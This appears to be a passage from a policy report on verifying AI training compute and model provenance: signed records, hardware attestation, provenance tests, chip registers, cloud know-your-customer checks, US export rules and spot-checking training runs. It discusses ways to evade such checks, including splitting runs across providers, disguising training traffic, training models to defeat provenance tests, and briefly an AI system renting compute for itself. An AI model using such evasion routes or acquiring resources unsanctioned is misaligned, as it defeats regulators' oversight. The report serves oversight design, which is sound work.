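Sharif has no separate record for fine-tuning and no field for training compute. Fine-tuning is covered by C2PA, a standards group whose system records the origin and editing of media files. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends that system's idea of "ingredients" to models. A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning data. So does an adapter, a small add-on network that works only with the model it was trained for. A version saved partway through training lists the previous saved version and the data used since. A model's answers can also list that model as an ingredient, so synthetic training data could be traced to the model that generated it if the developer kept the labels.

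With links like these, each record needs to contain only the compute for its own stage. The customer's record would show 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and a program could follow the links back through the developer's records and add up the 1.75 × 10^26. The links also make merged models easier to count, because a shared ancestor appears on both branches with the same hash, so the program can count it once.

Finally, someone has to check the chain before the model goes into use. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that examines each model and then allows, quarantines or blocks it. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public site, in a file format that can run hidden code when opened. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing, and the team must find a signed copy or convert the file to a safer format. If the organisation can also open the file in an isolated test environment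 and sees it try to contact outside servers, the gate blocks it. Their four-page position paper describes a planned evaluation but reports no results.

In this example the team runs the gate to protect itself. A regulator needs companies to check records even when they have nothing to fear from the file. McKernon and colleagues would give them a reason to check by fining businesses that use a model that should have been registered but wasn't. But their public search covers only names, so a business could confirm that a model called X is registered without knowing whether the file on its server is X. Publishing the hash next to the name would fix this and reveal little confidential information.

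It would not help a customer who uses a model over the internet and never receives the weights. For these customers, Sharif has the provider sign every answer with a key tied to a particular set of weights, and the customer can follow the chain back from those weights. The customer still has to trust that the provider loaded those weights and not a cheaper model's. Sharif leaves room in the deployment record for hardware evidence of which weights were loaded.

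### Evidence from a Trusted Platform Module

Hardware can also supply evidence about training. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a proof of concept built by the start-up Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. AICert relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers that stores keys and keeps a protected record of hashes.

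When the machine starts, the TPM records hashes of its firmware, its start-up program and important system files, so any change to them would show. The system then adds the training instructions and data to the record, and the finished weights at the end. The resulting certificate ties the weights to the code, data and amount of compute that produced them. Aguirre and Millet point out that the same code and data can give different weights each time, so repeating the training and comparing the hashes would not be a reliable alternative.

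AICert demonstrated this for fine-tuning on graphics processors, the chips most developers use. An earlier project, Model Transparency, did not support these chips. Aguirre and Millet give no model size, chip count or compute total, and they describe the fine-tuning run as a stand-in for full training. The demonstration therefore provides little evidence about runs that use thousands of chips for months, the kind a compute threshold is meant to cover.

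AICert required the training data to be publicly available online and the work to run on Microsoft's Azure cloud. No outside party had audited the system, and nobody had tested how well it resists attack. It used a virtual TPM, which the cloud provider's software supplies in place of a separate physical component. A verifier who accepts the certificate is therefore trusting Microsoft, although Aguirre and Millet say the method needs no trusted third party.

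Some of their claims go beyond what the method can do. They write that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), yet they list detecting poisoned models and data as unfinished work. The certificate can establish which data was used, but someone still has to examine that data.

This kind of hardware evidence has to be created during the training run. A developer that first considers registration just before release, as McKernon and colleagues' timetable allows, could submit only its own account of the run. If regulators want certificates, they will have to say so before training starts.

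### False statements and lost records

A signature proves who made a statement but doesn't prove that the statement is true. If a developer uses 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP but reports 8 × 10^24 in the signed record, the signature is still valid, the hash still matches the weights, and every link in the chain still passes verification. Sharif's sample record for training data includes a statement that all the material is licensed, but the signature shows only that the developer made that statement.

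Signing is still of some use against a dishonest developer, because the developer cannot later deny the figure or quietly change it. A regulator that discovers the true total therefore has proof of a false statement. This depends on the developer keeping control of its keys. Sharif notes that a thief with the main key could forge the whole chain, and recommends storing that key in dedicated hardware and involving several people in each use.

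Honest users can accidentally separate a model from its record. Compressing a model to run on a laptop changes its weights, as do fine-tuning and merging, and the new file has a new hash that appears in no register. Unless the person who made the change also writes a linked record, the gate can quarantine the file for lack of evidence but cannot determine whether the model descends from a licensed one.

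Concealing a model's origin takes hardly more effort. A company could download an open model, fine-tune it lightly, and sign a new record stating that it trained the result from scratch. The new chain of records would be complete and would pass verification at every step. A developer can also use distillation, training its model on another model's outputs without copying any files, and it will not list the other model in its record. Sharif cites a case from February 2026 in which three AI laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges to extract abilities from a leading model.

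### Testing for an undeclared parent

Researchers have tried to detect such relationships from the models themselves. Some methods compare weights or internal activity, which requires access to the suspect model's internals. Others only need the model's answers to questions, so a regulator could use them on a model available only as an online service.

A fine-tuned model still tends to answer like its parent, and *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses this for a test of the second kind. The test gives the suspect model and its possible parent the same random prompts, chosen so that the next word is hard to guess, and counts how often the first token of the reply is the same. It then does the same for the suspect and each of a set of unrelated control models. If the suspect matches the possible parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and matches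 no control on more than 480, the test reports that the suspect descends from that parent, because a gap that large would almost never arise by chance.

In trials on more than 600 public models with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters, 90 to 95 per cent of the models the test identified as descendants really were, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true descendants. The test limits the risk of a chance error to 5 per cent, but it cannot correct for poorly chosen controls. If the suspect model writes computer code and the controls are general models, an unrelated code model may look like its parent. If one of the controls is itself a descendant, the test may miss a real relationship. Heavy fine-tuning can also erase the similarity between parent and descendant.

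*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) found a more practical weakness in the 2025 method. In a test on 770 pairs of models, the method scored a related pair above an unrelated one 55.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The main cause was formatting differences. A base model usually receives plain text, while a chat model receives the same text wrapped in markers that show who is speaking, which changes the first word of the reply. When Zhang and colleagues gave every model plain text, the figure rose to 98.8 per cent. A regulator testing someone else's online service may not be able to choose the format.

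The paper's own method, Stemma, tests whether a suspect model derives from a source model by looking for shared mistakes. It selects 40 multiple-choice questions that the source model consistently gets wrong in a way an unrelated model rarely does. It then gives the suspect these questions with the options in different orders and counts how often it picks the same wrong answer. With the threshold set so that 1 per cent of unrelated pairs raised a false alarm, Stemma detected 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8 per cent). The related models included fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled versions, and some of the unrelated models had similar designs and training methods. Once the questions are ready, a check takes about 38 seconds.

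Even a 1 per cent false alarm rate produces many false positives if a regulator screens many models. Suppose 50 out of 10,000 public models descend from a licensed one. Stemma would find about 44 of them and wrongly flag about 100 others, so fewer than a third of the flagged models would be real descendants. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a score as the only basis for enforcement. A score is better used as a reason to ask a developer for its training records. A positive result also doesn't show how much compute the suspect used, or which of the two models came first.

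The models in this study had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the 500 billion of the invented base model. Both teams assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test. Stemma takes its questions from a public set, so a developer could train its model to answer them differently. Zhang and colleagues suggest using private questions, but they have not tested the method against an opponent who adapts.

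*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) instead uses the original developer's training data, including the order in which the model saw it. An independently trained model should show no trace of that order, which allows an exact test whose false-alarm risk follows from the statistics and does not depend on a choice of control models. Developers rarely want to disclose their data, though they might reveal part of the sequence, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The tests also require either a great deal of text from the suspect model or the retraining of several models. A passport could make this kind of evidence more credible if the developer recorded a hash of the training order at the time, because the hash would show that the order was not invented after a dispute began.

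## Evidence from chip registers and cloud providers

To catch a false compute figure in a signed record, a regulator needs data from someone who gains nothing from a low figure. Chip makers and dealers know how many chips they sold and to whom, and cloud providers know who rented chips and for how long.

### What a chip register would record

A chip register would track each chip from the factory to the scrapyard. The manufacturer would open the entry with a serial number, the type of chip and its rated speed, and each seller would add the buyer, the date and the delivery address. A chip stays where it is when its owner rents it out, so the register would also need a rental entry or a link to the owner's customer records. Owners would have to prove that a chip had been destroyed, because otherwise they could write off working chips as broken and keep using them.

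American export law now requires part of the sales record. Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. If the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, the seller needs no licence but must report the transaction by the start of the next month. The table compares a full register with the contents of these reports, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists them.

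| Event | What a full register would need | What the monthly reports contain |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Serial number, type, rated speed | Product name, stock code and rated speed, but no serial number |
| Sale or export | Seller, buyer, date, delivery address | The parties and their ultimate parents, destination, any further end users, quantity, date |
| Rental | Customer, number of chips, hours | No usage figures |
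| Destruction | Date and proof | Nothing |

Without serial numbers, an inspector who finds 5,000 chips at a site cannot tell whether they are the 5,000 in the report. Malaysia may soon collect evidence from data centres. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that they would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Power use is a useful check on the declared number of chips. At the rate Sastry and colleagues give for H100s, 5,000 chips draw a little over 6 megawatts before cooling, so a site that declared 5,000 chips but drew 20 megawatts would need to explain the difference.

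### Diverted chips

A register also misses chips that buyers secretly resell, and trade statistics are a poor guide to how many there are. After the United States tightened its controls on China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes the rise largely to new data centres that rented computing power to Chinese companies, which appeared to be legal, but adds that some chips probably went on to China. Import figures don't distinguish chips that stayed in these data centres from chips that were sent on. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) quotes BIS's finding of "an unacceptable risk of diversion" in five countries, but that finding doesn't measure how many chips were diverted.

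Even a small gap in a chip register could matter. About 3,250 H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days perform 10^25 operations, the European threshold. If a register covered 99.6 per cent of a million such chips, the 4,000 missing from it would be enough for that run. Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 in the same time would take about 32,500 chips, so a register with a few gaps would be a better safeguard for the American threshold than for the European one. The register would also miss every chip sold before it opened, unless the owners registered them voluntarily.

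### Location checks

A location check tests whether a chip is still at its registered location. In one design, the chip holds a secret key that nobody can copy out. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the server receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the number, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away.

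Delays can make a chip look further away than it is but never closer. A slow reply is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that anyone has moved the chip. If a chip doesn't reply, it may have been smuggled, or it may be broken or in storage. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key, because another machine can then answer in the chip's place.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before both houses of the US Congress (S. 1705 and H.R. 3447), would require location checks for export-controlled chips. It was still a bill in March 2026, when the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it. The association's president, John Neuffer, objected to "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that they could undermine global trust in American chips (*SIA Statement on Chip Security Act*, 2026). This is a fair objection to building an untried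 mechanism into every chip at once, but it would not apply to a register that relied on sales records and inspections.

Even a perfect location check shows only where a chip is. A company in another country can rent the chip over the internet while it stays at its registered location, so a regulator who wants to know who is using the chip has to ask the cloud provider.

### Knowing the customer

When Janet Egan and Lennart Heim wrote *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* in 2023, American cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting their AI chips. Under Egan and Heim's proposed scheme, a provider would add up the operations each customer uses. Once a customer passed a threshold, the provider would have to verify the customer's identity, keep records and watch for fraud. The provider would also report customers that matched the government's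 "high-risk" profiles, and the government could tell the provider to refuse them. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and revise the threshold with industry as training became more efficient.

Egan and Heim prefer customer checks by cloud providers to tighter limits on chip sales because a provider can end a rental at any time, whereas a government cannot recall an exported chip. They also want the checks to confirm that each customer is a legitimate legal entity, partly in case an AI system tries to rent computing power for itself.

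The threshold is practical because providers already bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours can be converted into operations. For example, the 30,000-chip run from the section on counting would be billed as about 83 million chip-hours. A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so the customer cannot have used more than 3 × 10^26 operations. The true figure is lower by an amount that depends on utilisation.

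A provider that wanted to catch every run above 10^26 would therefore have to assume high utilisation. At 60 per cent, a run in 16-bit arithmetic reaches 10^26 after about 46 million chip-hours, and a run in 8-bit takes half that. At 20 per cent, 46 million chip-hours in 16-bit come to only 3.3 × 10^25, so the provider would also flag some customers who had used a third of the threshold. That seems acceptable if a flag leads only to an identity check, but if it led to a licence application, the provider would also need to measure utilisation.

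### Telling training from inference

Billing records show how much computing a customer used, but not what it was for. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that providers could often work this out from information they already have. Every provider also has access to basic technical data on how its hardware is being used. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to recognise a large training run and measure its compute without opening the customer's code or data.

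Training and inference tend to look different from outside. A large pre-training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, and the chips constantly exchange updates to the weights. Inference usually runs on many small groups of chips, with little traffic between groups, and the load rises and falls with the number of users. A cloud provider could look for these patterns in the number of chips a customer reserves, the traffic between them and the power they draw.

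The accuracy of such a classifier is uncertain. Heim and colleagues say providers could likely develop one, and they list evasion among the unsolved problems. A developer who knew which signals the provider was watching could break up the run or disguise it with pointless traffic.

Problems also arise with honest customers, because some of the compute used to train a model is inference. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time producing answers, and a teacher model that writes practice problems runs only inference. A provider would correctly classify the hypothetical teacher's 2 × 10^25 FLOP as inference, yet the European Commission counts it towards training. The safest evidence for a passport is therefore the customer's total usage by cluster and date, with the developer explaining which parts belong to which model.

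Providers cannot see everything a passport should contain. Heim and colleagues say a provider cannot check which data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. They hope that confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide a customer's work even from the provider, will eventually let customers prove these details without revealing the rest.

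### Split work and private data centres

Customers can stay below a provider's threshold by using several providers. If a developer divided the 83 million chip-hours equally among three companies, each would bill about 28 million, well short of the 46 million that would trigger a check. The developer would not need a fast connection between them, because it could train for a month with one company, save the weights, and continue with the next.

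Egan and Heim therefore want providers to cooperate with one another and with the US government. Competitors who share customer information may break antitrust law, so Egan and Heim ask the government to publish guidance on what providers may exchange. It would be simpler for each provider to report large customers to one government office, which could add up the totals. The reporting threshold would have to be well below the legal one, or none of the three providers in the example would report anything. The office would also have to recognise when subsidiaries and shell companies belong to the same customer.

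Many of the largest developers own their data centres or have close ties to the company that owns them. Heim and colleagues point out that Meta supplies most of its own computing power, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships with the cloud companies that served them. They want the rules to cover internal use, so that a company could not avoid them by failing to list itself as a customer.

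Extending the duty to these companies gives the regulator a second set of records, but the same firm keeps both. The regulator may still catch a careless mistake in the passport by checking it against the data centre's logs, and several employees would have to cooperate to falsify those logs. However, the logs are not independent evidence, as a bill from an unrelated company would be. If a developer owns its chips, outside evidence has to come from the chip seller, the electricity supplier or an inspector. This is a serious limitation, because the companies most likely to train above the thresholds are among those most able to build their own data centres.

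### The US remote-access rule

BIS made customer checks an export requirement in an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, published on 16 November 2026. The rule took effect on 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027. It includes the five-country licence described above and section 744.24 of the export regulations, which deals with companies that rent computing power from abroad.

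Under that section, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. These have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or any of about two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The limit is 12 million in "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP), a measure of the chips' combined speed. It applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones operating as a pool.

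A supplier counts as knowing about a prohibited use if it is aware of a high probability of one, and it cannot protect itself by not asking. It must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the customers. If the data centre refuses to answer or cannot, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

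A data centre also needs permission if, after delivery, it begins to supply a listed-country company above the limit, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the supplier files a report. However, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule's preamble seems to contradict this exemption by requiring a licence after 90 days.

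The clause closest to a compute passport concerns customers who train models for someone else. According to the preamble, as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the licence requirement also applies when a data centre serves a customer from an unlisted country, if that customer trains models for a company from a listed country, helps train them, or provides models to it. Read literally, this could include a European developer that rents chips in Norway and sells access to its model to a company in China.

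A data centre might be able to tell from usage data that a customer is training a large model, but it has no obvious way to find out who ordered the training. Katten advises data centres to obtain statements from customers about what they will use the chips for, including training, and to write audit and termination rights into their contracts. The evidence therefore still depends on the customer's word, although a false statement would breach the contract and might expose the customer to an export investigation.

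BIS may also lack the authority for parts of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise that its regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. The House passed that bill in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule.

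The rule also has a large geographical gap. Chips installed in an American data centre have not been exported, so the rule does not cover computing power rented from a facility in the United States, as National Law Review points out. It also does not create a record of any model. When the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded its *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025, which it had never enforced, it removed a control on the export of certain model weights. Under the rescinded rule, cloud companies were to treat a request to help train a controlled model for certain foreign customers as a warning sign, which tied the provider's duty to a particular set of weights.

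### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Each multiply-and-add step counts as two operations. National Law Review lists the Nvidia H100's TPP as 15,832. Dividing by 16 gives a peak of about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, close to the 10^15 used in the examples here. It takes 758 H100s to exceed the limit, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which fit in five large racks.

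In the same way, 12 million TPP is equivalent to 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, chips at the limit could perform the following amounts of computation.

| Number format | 20% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 60% utilisation | Theoretical peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit | 2.3 × 10^24 | 4.7 × 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

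A customer at the limit would need about 13 months to reach the European threshold of 10^25, and more than ten years to reach 10^26, at 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. The limit is strict compared with the laws on models. WilmerHale expects it to affect more companies than the AI Diffusion Rule would have, because that rule allowed exporters to ship more than twice as much without a licence.

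BIS limits the speed of computing but not the total amount. A company that stays at 700 H100s can keep them running for years. It could also rent 700 from each of ten unrelated data centres, giving it more than nine times the permitted capacity in total. If it combined them for a single training run, BIS might regard them as linked, but separate experiments, or stages run one after another, would be harder to treat that way. To know how much compute went into a model, a regulator would need a record of the hours the chips ran as well as a count of the chips.

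### Privacy and trade secrets

Cloud customers have good reason to object to their provider reporting on them. From the size and timing of a training run, a competitor can work out when to expect a new model and how much its developer spent. Egan and Heim reply that providers already know how much each customer uses, so a scheme based on that figure requires no new intrusion. That answers the objection to collecting the data, but customers may still not want a government office to hold the same figures for every large developer in the country.

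A stronger reply is that the rules would affect few customers. Heim and colleagues would apply them only to workloads that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, which excludes nearly all universities and ordinary businesses. They would also limit the information to identity, type of workload and amount of compute. Many of these developers already have to tell an authority about their models under the laws described earlier, so the provider would mainly confirm what they had reported.

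The November rule is harder to defend on these grounds because the information passes through a commercial supplier. A data centre has to give its chip supplier enough detail about its customer checks to satisfy BIS, and that supplier may also sell to the data centre's competitors. The data centre could send the evidence directly to BIS, or to an auditor who told the supplier only whether the checks were adequate, but BIS expects the supplier to hold the information.

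Foreign customers have a further concern, because a provider that reports to the US government may be reporting on a company or public body in a country with its own privacy laws. Heim and colleagues accept that this could make American providers less attractive abroad and push developers towards countries with weaker oversight. They propose international standards that protect privacy, and say the scheme depends on other governments adopting it too. Until they do, a developer can avoid the provider's checks by renting compute elsewhere, although the new data centre would still need a chip supplier.

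## Checking that a declared training run took place as described

A cloud provider's bill may show that a developer used 83 million chip-hours, but not that those hours produced the weights in the passport. To check that, an inspector has to test the developer's claim that the weights came from the declared data, code and amount of compute. Repeating the whole run would double the compute, which for the hypothetical 500-billion-parameter base model means another 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The developer would also have to hand over its data, code and weights, the trade secrets it most wants to keep. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to test small, randomly chosen parts of a run without showing the inspector what is in them.

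### Snapshots and training transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an influential early design. An inspector checks whether two records of the same run agree, where one record is made by the chips and the other is kept by the developer.

The chips' record consists of snapshots. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly freezes the chip and copies the weights in its memory. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each copy is only a fragment. The developer stores the fragment, and the firmware either keeps a hash of it where the developer cannot change it, or signs the hash and sends it to a server the inspector trusts. The timing has to be unpredictable because otherwise the developer could load false weights just before each snapshot.

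The developer records the run in a training transcript, which contains the training data in the order they were used, the settings and random seed, and full copies of the weights saved at regular intervals, called checkpoints. At first, the inspector receives only hashes of these.

The inspector then picks some of the developer's chips at random and examines them on site or at a neutral location. The inspector confirms each chip's serial number, looks for signs of tampering and reads the snapshot hashes. The developer must supply a transcript for every snapshot, even one from a small experiment, because the inspector can't tell how big a run was from a fragment of the weights.

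The two records are compared in a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer loads the real transcript there, and the cluster checks it against the hashes. For a sample of segments, the cluster then repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and compares its result with the checkpoint the developer saved. If these match and the snapshot fits into the sequence, the inspector can accept the transcript and calculate the training compute from the number of steps and the size of the model. The cluster can also run programs that check compliance with other rules, for example by testing whether the data included code for cyberattacks, and release only the result.

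Shavit describes this as a high-level design with unsolved problems. Firmware could not reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Many chips already in use lacked the necessary security features. The hardest problem is proving that a transcript is the original and not a plausible substitute.

### How many segments and chips to check

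If a fraction f of the segments in a transcript is false, one random check misses the false ones with probability 1 − f, and k checks all miss them with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose the developer divides the base model's run into 1,000 segments and 5 per cent of them are false. If the inspector checks 60 segments, the probability of finding at least one false segment is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. If only 1 per cent are false, that probability falls to 45 per cent, and the inspector needs about 300 checks to reach 95 per cent.

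Each segment here takes 1.2 × 10^23 operations to repeat, so 60 checks use 6 per cent of the original run's compute. Dividing the run into 10,000 segments instead would cut that to 0.6 per cent, because the number of checks depends on f, not on the length of the run. But the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. At two bytes per weight, each checkpoint takes up a terabyte, so 10,000 take up ten petabytes, not counting the optimiser state (running averages that the training program needs to resume).

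Random checks work best against misreporting throughout the transcript. If a developer reports only half the steps it took in each segment, the first check will reveal this. If only one of 1,000 segments is false, 60 random checks will miss it 94 per cent of the time. An inspector should therefore also select some segments deliberately, such as those with unusually large weight changes.

The same kind of arithmetic determines how many chips to inspect. A run of about 10^25 operations would occupy 314 H100s for a year at full speed. If the developer owns 100,000 of these chips, there is about a 0.3 per cent chance that a randomly chosen one was used in the run. Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of finding a snapshot from the run, assuming each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. For a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations, which needs many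 more chips, 60 inspections would be enough.

Monitoring the whole world for training runs of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming there are ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. The calculation applies to runs that reach twice the threshold, because a snapshot from the first half of a run would show only a model that was still within the limit. To catch runs at the threshold itself, inspectors would have to aim for half of it and inspect roughly twice as many chips.

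### Why identical runs give different numbers

All of this assumes that repeating a segment gives the same weights, but on graphics processors, rounding often makes them differ. For example, a chip that keeps only three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they divide each sum among thousands of small processors and may add the partial results in whatever order they arrive. Training carries each difference into the next step, so the weights from two runs with the same data and code gradually diverge.

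Inspectors can allow for this by accepting a segment if the repeated weights W′ are close enough to the saved weights W:

‖W − W′‖ < ε

The tolerance ε is hard to set. If it is so tight that one in 1,000 honestly reported segments fails, about 6 per cent of honest developers will fail at least one of 60 checks. If it is loose enough to pass every honestly reported segment, it will also pass some false ones, and a developer could deliberately make small changes without failing the check. Longer segments drift further and need a larger tolerance.

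The alternative is to make training exactly repeatable by fixing the order of every addition, which slows the chips down. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) measured the slowdown on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on eight H100s. Each training step took 1.6 per cent longer with texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2 per cent longer with texts of 8,192. Most of the delay came from the backward pass through attention.

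Even then, hardware faults would cause some mismatches. Chips occasionally produce a wrong value without reporting an error, about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours according to studies cited by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. A run of ten million chip-hours would therefore contain 100 to 1,000 of these errors, and a single error looks just like deliberate tampering. An inspector needs a procedure for investigating mismatches before accusing anyone.

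### Proofs of learning and of training data

Checking a training run by re-running segments of it predates compute regulation. Jia and colleagues proposed the method in 2021, calling it "proof of learning", so that a model's owner could show that someone had stolen the model. The owner presents the training transcript, and a verifier checks that the initial weights look random and repeats selected segments. A thief who has only the finished weights and the unordered data should find it hard to invent a transcript that passes. According to Shavit, however, later papers showed that forged transcripts could evade the original test, and defences against them remained rules of thumb without a mathematical guarantee.

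A regulator faces a harder version of the problem, because the suspect is now the developer, who has the true transcript and may be willing to spend more than the original training cost on a forgery. Shavit suggests that developers commit to the data and settings before training starts, when they can't know what weights the run will produce. They would also have to generate the initial weights from a short, known seed, so that they couldn't present one long run as several short ones. Developers can't commit in advance to reinforcement learning data, because most of it doesn't exist before training starts.

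Choi and colleagues studied this problem in 2023 under the name "proof of training data". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides it into two tests. A declaration is faithful if running the declared program gives the claimed results, which an inspector can check by rerunning samples of the computation. It is unique if nobody could practically have produced a faithful declaration without doing the declared work. Uniqueness depends on restricting how developers train, for example by requiring them to put the data in a verifiably random order. Such rules remove choices a forger would need, but they also rule out some ordinary ones, such as saving the best data for last.

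*SciCheck* (2026), one of several schemes from that year that refine the checks, has the trainer publish a hash of the checkpoints at the end of each epoch (one pass through the data). After the hash is published, a public source of randomness determines which segments the verifier will test. The trainer keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest, so it never stores more than one epoch of checkpoints plus the selected segments. That would solve the storage problem above for many models, but large language models often see most of their data only once, so their developers would have to publish hashes and sample segments more often than once an epoch, perhaps every day. The scheme also measures any mismatch relative to how far the weights moved during the segment, which is fairer than using one fixed tolerance for the whole run.

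*Training Witnesses* (2026) focuses on what happens between updates. The weights and optimiser state at the end of each update must match those at the start of the next, so a developer can't insert undeclared training. In *OVIG* (2026), a committee repeats the chosen intervals on its own device and keeps everything else the same, so if the developer is honest, any mismatch comes from the hardware alone. All three approaches still require the verifier to run part of the training, and for a confidential model that requires something like Shavit's trusted cluster.

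### Recording network traffic

Rival governments would struggle to build a trusted cluster, because neither would trust a chip that the other had made or could have altered. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft on an online forum, describes a system designed to work without any chip that both sides trust, and to work with existing data centres within weeks or months of an agreement.

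The system collects evidence from the network cables rather than from inside the AI chips. Simple devices called taps copy all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of servers and compute hashes of it. The taps send only the hashes to the verifier, and the developer keeps the traffic itself and a list of what each part contains. The developer also receives a copy of everything the taps send and recomputes the hashes, so it would notice if a tap leaked anything else.

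Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the developer must produce the matching data inside a sealed facility in its own data centre. The facility contains at least three small clusters, which the developer, the verifier and a third party each supply or trust. Every cluster separately repeats the recorded computation and checks whether it complied with the rules. The facility releases a result only if the clusters agree, and it normally reveals nothing beyond which hashes the verifier tested. The parts both sides must trust are optical splitters and one-way links, which contain no computing logic and which engineers can inspect under a microscope.

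The draft's target is for the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent, but nobody has measured the cost of a working system. Some parts already exist in other industries. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, used 60 commercial devices to record its network traffic. The author has also shown that software can exactly reproduce the answers of Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. But engineers were still testing whether optical splitters work at the speeds of AI networks, and nobody had built the hard-wired device that would remove hidden signals from the traffic.

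The design's main limitation for a compute passport is that it deals mostly with inference. A user's request and the model's answer are small and cross the edge of a server group, where a tap can easily record them. During training, the chips exchange enormous amounts of data within the cluster, so the verifier would have to treat the entire cluster as one group or sample the much faster internal links. The author recommends starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until training checks are ready. These audits can test what a model does but can't establish how much compute went into it.

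### The dispute over reproducibility

The draft depends on computations being exactly repeatable, and a commenter on the forum argued that it greatly underestimates the burden this creates. Every part of the software has to be repeatable, including the mathematical libraries, the communication between chips, the compiler and the data pipeline. Some operations have no repeatable version, chip makers keep much of the code closed, and any update may break what worked before. The commenter expected this burden to slow most legitimate work and push it onto unmonitored hardware.

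The author replied that exact repetition was already normal for inference under the same conditions. Results varied only in operations where several processors update the same number in no fixed order, and DeepSeek had made the inference code for its V4 model fully repeatable. Developers have their own reason to want repeatability, which is that it makes reinforcement learning more stable. The developer would have to record the chip type, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and the number of requests in each batch.

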